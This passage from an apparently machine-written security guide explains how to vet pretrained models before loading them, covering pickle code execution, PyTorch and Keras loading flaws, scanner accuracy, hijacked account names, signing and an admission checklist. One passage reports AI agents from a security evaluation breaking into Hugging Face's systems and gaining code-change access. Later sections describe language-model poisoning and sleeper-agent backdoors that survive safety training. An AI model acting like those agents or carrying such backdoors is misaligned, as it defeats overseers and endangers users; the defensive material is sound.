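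The exception should also cover only one package. With pip, `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` removes the waiting period for the whole command, so the installer could fetch brand-new versions of other packages too. Naming the exact fixed version and adding `--no-deps` prevents this, but the team must then confirm that the existing dependencies are still compatible.

To test the waiting period, someone can try to install a package version released that day. The installation should fail. Besides the machine that runs the service, the test is worth repeating on programmers' laptops and build servers, because the LiteLLM and Mistral AI attacks both began with credentials stolen from such places.

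## Checking a pretrained model before loading it

A downloaded model needs the same caution as a new package, because loading it can run an attacker's code. Three different things can be wrong with it:

| Danger | When it does harm | Do CVE records cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains code that runs when a program loads it | During loading | Usually not |
| The library that loads the file has a flaw | During loading or first use | Yes |
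| Someone trained the weights to misbehave | While the model is working | Usually not |

The CVE Program's rules mostly don't cover harmful model files, just as they mostly don't cover malicious packages. Even if a CNA assigned a CVE ID to a harmful model file, the record would be hard for scanners to use, because they compare package versions and programs usually identify a model by account name and model name. A scanner can therefore warn about flaws in the loading library but not about the model itself.

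### How a pickle file runs code

A program that is using a model holds it in memory as objects, such as arrays of numbers and the layers that use them. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes. Loading the model turns the bytes back into objects, a process called deserialization.

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects. Python follows the instructions one at a time, keeping intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that later instructions can use, as Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO*. To rebuild an array with two rows and three columns, a file might contain these instructions:

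1. Import the function that builds arrays.
2. Put the shape, 2 by 3, on the stack.
3. Call the function with that shape.
4. Fill the new array with six numbers.
5. Stop and return the array.

A pickle file is dangerous because it can make Python import and call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands, with whatever values the file supplies. This happens during loading, so an attack can work even if the victim never uses the model.

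Harmless models need some of the same functions as malicious ones. For example, many YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use Python's `getattr` to look up attributes by name while they load. An attacker could use `getattr` too, so its presence doesn't show whether a file is malicious.

Python's `pickletools` module prints a pickle file's instructions without running them. Qin and colleagues used it to check hundreds of files by hand, but this is slow. The files in their tests needed an average of 2,995 recorded steps to load.

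### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, developed a format called safetensors that stores only data. A file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and byte range in the file, and the numbers follow. A 2 by 3 array of 32-bit numbers needs 24 bytes, so the loader can check that the array's byte range is exactly that long.

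Pickle files can contain instructions that import and call functions, so an attacker can use one to run code without finding a bug. Safetensors has no such instructions, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader, such as one in the code that reads the header.

The format also leaves out the code for the model's layers. For common designs, an installed library such as transformers already contains this code. Other models come with their own Python files, which transformers runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The publisher's code then has the same access as any other program the user runs, even if the weights are in safetensors. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that sharing weights alone moves the need for trust to the layers, data preparation and other packages.

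Some repositories offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats. In transformers, setting `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if there is no safetensors file, so the program can't silently fall back on pickle.

### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's standard loading function, `torch.load`, reads pickle files. With `weights_only=True`, it allows only a short list of functions for rebuilding arrays and other simple data, and stops with an error if the file uses anything else. This has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

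The restricted mode has itself had serious flaws. CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the restriction on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists 2.6.0 as the fixed version. The person who found the flaw noted that PyTorch's documentation treated the restricted mode as safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*. People who had followed that advice were exposed too. The CVE record appeared on 18 April 2025, more than two months after the fixed version, so those who updated routinely were protected before any alert.

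Sources differ on when the attack takes effect. According to the CVE record, it happens when a program loads the model, while Digregorio and colleagues say it happens when the model makes a prediction. Both could be right if the restricted mode accepts a file it should refuse and the harmful step runs later. A safety test should therefore load the model and run a few predictions.

OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another flaw in the restricted mode, CVE-2026-24747, published in January 2026 with a severity of 8.8. PyTorch did not properly check some pickle instructions or the declared sizes of stored data, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, including version 2.6.0, which has the fix for the 2025 flaw but not for this one.

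Some scanners may miss the 2026 flaw because of a naming mistake. OSV's copy of GitHub's reviewed advisory lists the flaw under a PyPI package called `pytorch`, with only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 affected. But people install PyTorch from PyPI as `torch`, and `pytorch` is a placeholder. A scanner that relied on this entry alone would not warn someone running `torch` 2.9, so it is worth checking the installed version directly.

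Even with these flaws, the restricted mode is much safer than ordinary pickle loading. Its main cost is that it rejects many honest models.

### Keras's loading flaws

A model built with Keras, a neural network library, can contain a Lambda layer, which stores a Python function written by the model's author. Keras has a safe mode that refuses to load such functions, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. CVE-2025-1550 let a file in the newer `.keras` format run code even in safe mode, and CVE-2025-9906 let a model file turn safe mode off.

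Old model files can be a problem even with a new version of Keras. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that Keras used its older, vulnerable loading code for models saved by version 2.12 or earlier. An attacker could therefore supply a file in the old format to exploit that code. A team that doesn't need old models can refuse to load them.

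Hugging Face added a rule from the security company Protect AI to detect CVE-2025-1550, but other scanners on the site still missed the vulnerability weeks later, according to Digregorio and colleagues.

### Detecting attacks by their effects

Digregorio and colleagues tried to detect malicious models without knowing which flaw an attacker would use. Loading a model normally requires only a few kinds of interaction with the operating system, such as reading the model's file and reserving memory. Their tool, RE-MOAT, records every request the program makes to Linux while loading or using a model, and raises an alert if a request is not on a list of expected ones.

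The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They made separate lists for loading and prediction, because a request can be normal at one stage and suspicious at the other.

To test the tool, they chose eight CVE records, seven for Keras and one for PyTorch. They turned the published demonstrations into four kinds of attack:

- planting code where Python would later run it
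- stealing a private file
- revealing the victim's internet address
- adding a key that would let the attacker log in

Five of the flaws allowed all four attacks, and the other three each allowed one in a reduced form, making 23 test exploits. Four more exploits used a then-undisclosed weakness in a Keras layer. RE-MOAT detected all 27, as well as four attacks from earlier research that act when a TensorFlow model makes a prediction.

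The researchers used vulnerable versions of the libraries or turned their protections off, so the results show that RE-MOAT could detect the attacks, but not whether PyTorch's restricted mode or Keras's safe mode would have blocked them. None of the exploits was designed to evade RE-MOAT. It has no defence against a malicious model that behaves normally whenever it detects monitoring, so such a model might pass.

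The researchers also collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. They could analyse the loading of 77,974 of them, and RE-MOAT flagged 23. They confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some ran system commands, and others gave a remote attacker control of the command line.

That is about one malicious file in 3,400, but the true rate could be higher. Nobody checked the unflagged files by hand, and the analysis left out 12 percent of the files because they needed extra packages. It also covered only loading, so it would have missed attacks that begin when the model makes its first prediction.

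### How many models still use pickle

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 files that needed pickle, in 929 of the repositories (9.3 percent). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format.

*PickleFuzzer* (2026), however, cites one estimate that 80 percent of open models used pickle in 2023, and another that monthly downloads of pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. The share has probably fallen since 2023, but not necessarily from 80 percent to the 9.3 percent found by Qin and colleagues, who looked only at new, popular repositories. Downloads of pickle repositories could rise while the share fell because people were downloading more models overall.

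Counts of pickle models also depend on how the files are identified. *PickleBall* (2025) identified formats by file extension and counted every `.bin` file as pickle. Qin and colleagues also began with extensions, but then tested the 1,266 suspected pickle files that had no Hugging Face scan result and found that 580 did not need pickle. An extension is enough reason to suspect a file, but it isn't a reliable way to count pickle models.

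### What scanners flag and what they miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the results next to the files. Qin and colleagues found these results for the pickle files in their sample:

| Result on Hugging Face | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No result | 685 | 7.2% |

All 21 "unsafe" files were checked by hand and judged harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` normally. Nothing malicious was found in the 685 files without a scan result either, but a missing result is still a reason to run another scanner.

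Two recent studies measured how often tools reject harmless models and miss malicious ones. Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files to test their own scanner, DITTO, against three others. Digregorio and colleagues used an older collection of 334 models, 80 of them labelled malicious, to test RE-MOAT. They also tested PickleBall, a tool that works out which functions a model's library needs and blocks the rest.

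| Tool | Harmless rejected, Qin test | Malicious missed, Qin test | Harmless rejected, Digregorio test | Malicious missed, Digregorio test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | – | – |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 37.8% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | – | – | 37.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall | – | – | 20.5% | 0% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | – | – |
| RE-MOAT | – | – | 0% | 26.2% |

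RE-MOAT missed 21 of the 80 because of a disagreement about what counts as malicious. Of those 21, 18 only printed a message or did something similar. Digregorio and colleagues consider all 21 harmless because they did not compromise the computer. With those 21 relabeled as harmless, RE-MOAT made no mistakes.

The older labels are more useful to a team deciding whether to accept a model. There is no good reason for a model to run a stranger's `print` command while it loads, and the author could replace the command with something worse in the next revision. A tool like RE-MOAT is therefore better used alongside a scanner that reads the file than in place of one.

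The percentages from Qin and colleagues' test exclude files that a tool could not scan. ModelScan could not scan about a fifth of the test files. Seven test files were packaged in a way that hid their pickle data from the three older scanners, so none of the three could process them, but the machine-learning library would still have found and loaded the data. A failed scan should therefore count as a rejection until someone has looked at the file.

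Fickling's false alarm rate was 99.5 percent in one test and 37.8 percent in the other. Qin and colleagues used its default settings, which accept only a few functions built into Python. Digregorio and colleagues describe a separate mode for machine-learning models, which probably explains much of the difference. Teams should try a scanner on models they already trust before relying on its alerts.

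DITTO raises fewer false alarms because it checks how a file uses each suspicious function. It traces the pickle instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to check whether the relevant steps look like normal loading. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the older scanners.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the main test. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it classified every file correctly. An attacker could also write text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt, which is weak evidence that it would resist others.

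When malicious files are rare, even a scanner with a low false alarm rate will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub has 78,000 pickle files and 23 are malicious, roughly the rate that RE-MOAT found. At DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7 percent, a scanner that caught all 23 would also flag about 546 harmless files, so about 4 percent of its alerts would be correct. At PickleScan's rate, it would flag about 22,400 harmless files. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the test included many files that are unusually hard to judge.

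False alarms are a smaller problem for a team that loads a few models a year, because the team can choose another model or ask the publisher for a safetensors version.

### Reused account names

Programs usually download a model by a name such as `example-lab/photo-answers`, which combines an account and a model. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how this could go wrong on Hugging Face:

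1. An author deletes an account, and its name becomes available again.
2. An attacker registers the name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name.
3. Programs that still use the old name download the attacker's model.

Moving a model to a new account can create the same problem. Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one, but the redirect stops working if the old account disappears and someone else takes its name. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, which had listed models from deleted accounts. Google then began checking for such models daily.

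The defence is to specify the exact revision by its Hugging Face commit hash, a long identifier computed from the revision's contents and history. An attacker who takes over a name can't realistically create a different revision with the same hash, so a download that requests the original hash fails. A branch name such as `main` doesn't protect against this, because it always points to the newest revision.

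Pinning the model to a specific revision also protects against changes made through a stolen account, as long as that revision predates the theft. If the model needs bundled code from another repository, that code's revision needs to be pinned too.

### Model signing

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool computes a hash of every file in a model, lists the hashes in one document and signs that document. The check fails if anyone later changes, adds or removes a file.

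A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an identity such as an email address or an automated build. NVIDIA began signing models in its catalogue in 2025. Many models on public sites still have no signature.

Anyone checking a signature needs to know who should have signed the files. A valid signature from an unknown email address proves only that the owner of that address signed them. The expected signer's identity should come from the publisher's website or another independent source, since an attacker who controls the model's page can change the verification instructions there.

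If there is no signature, a team can record a hash of each file when it accepts the model. This detects later changes, but it can't show that the first download was genuine.

### Whether the July 2026 break-in altered models

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). The company also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

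Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents gained permission to change some of the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. Public models were unaffected.

These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, although outside specialists supported it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no independent results as of 16 August. It also points out that the agents may have had the access to alter a release even if they didn't do so.

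The agents' first recorded action was on 9 July. Anyone who saved a model's hashes before then can compare them with those of the current files for the same revision, without relying on the company's review. Datasets are also worth checking, since the agents got in by uploading a malicious one that made Hugging Face's servers run code.

### An admission procedure

A team can combine these checks into one procedure for every new model and every new revision:

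1. **Choose the publisher and format.** Find the model through the publisher's own website, since copies with similar names are easy to create. Prefer safetensors, or GGUF, a similar data-only format that is popular for running language models on ordinary computers.
2. **Fix the revision.** Use the full commit hash for the weights, the settings and any code.
3. **Refuse bundled code.** Leave `trust_remote_code` off. If the model can't run without its own code, someone should read that code and keep a copy of the reviewed version.
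4. **Update the loading library.** For PyTorch, this means at least version 2.10.0. Leave its restricted mode on, and do the same with Keras's safe mode.
5. **Scan every file.** Treat alerts, missing results and failed scans as reasons to stop and investigate.
6. **Verify the signature.** Check that it belongs to the expected publisher. If there is none, record that fact and the files' hashes.
7. **Load the model in isolation.** Use a virtual machine or a tightly restricted container with no network access, passwords or customer data. Make some predictions too.
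8. **Record the result.** Add the model to the system's component list (SBOM) with its revision, hashes, test results and the name of the person who approved it.

During the isolated test, someone should watch for attempts to connect to the internet, start other programs or open unrelated files. Loading a file already on the computer should not require a network connection. On Linux, `strace` lists a program's requests to the operating system. The list is long, so it helps to compare it with the output for a trusted model of the same type.

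If a model is available only as a pickle file, the team can load it in the isolated environment and save the weights as safetensors. Loading the file can run malicious code, so the conversion needs a temporary machine that the team deletes afterwards. The new file will not contain the pickle instructions, but any hidden behaviour in the weights will remain.

For the photograph service from the earlier example, the record might look like this, with invented details:

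| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | `example-lab/photo-answers`, linked from the publisher's website |
| Revision | Full commit hash recorded |
| Files | Four safetensors files and two settings files, with a hash for each |
| Bundled code | None |
| Scans | No alerts from two scanners, with versions and dates recorded |
| Signature | None available |
| Isolated test | Answered 50 questions, with no network attempts or unexpected file access |
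| Decision | Accepted for this revision only |

The live service should use the tested files, copied from the team's own storage. If it downloads the model again each time it starts, it could receive files nobody has tested. Comparing the hashes of the files in the running service with those in the record will show whether any files differ from the tested ones.

The procedure also needs an occasional test. A team can save an object of a class it wrote and try to open the file in PyTorch's restricted mode. Loading should fail because the class is not on PyTorch's list of allowed classes. If the file opens, someone has probably turned the restriction off or added the class to the list.

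### Weights trained to misbehave

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. Smith and Ingram describe a well-known example in which a model recognised road signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. A model can have a backdoor even if its file contains no code.

An honest publisher can unknowingly release a backdoored model, because attackers can put text on websites that the publisher later uses for training. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), measured how much text this takes. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

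Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 of these documents, but the attack did not work reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's data. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents, however much other text the publisher collects.

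Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not establish whether 250 documents would be enough to affect much larger models or to cause more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The number matters less for a model from an unknown publisher, who could have controlled all of its training data.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a list of 10,000. There are 10,000⁴, or 10 quadrillion, possible sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

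Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

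Examining a model's internal activity has worked better in experiments. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used a statistical test to predict when backdoored models would misbehave. It scored above 99 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. But the researchers had created the backdoors themselves, and real ones may be harder to detect. The test also works only while the model is processing a prompt that contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a running service than to approving a file.

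Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient test can find by giving the model inputs and examining its outputs. For some simple kinds of model, even a tester with the weights and training data could not find it.

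Signatures and file scans don't reveal whether a model has a backdoor. A publisher can validly sign a model without knowing that it has one, and a scanner that looks for dangerous instructions won't detect a backdoor stored in the model's numerical weights. Smith and Ingram also cite attacks in which compressing a model to use less precise numbers activates the hidden behaviour, so even a thorough test of the original may miss it. A team should therefore test the compressed version that it will run.

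Since no check can rule out a backdoor, a team should limit what the model can do. A backdoored model in the photograph service could give wrong answers, but it could not send customer data to an attacker if the inference server had no access to that data. A model that controls other tools needs stricter limits, such as requiring a person's approval before it deletes files or spends money.
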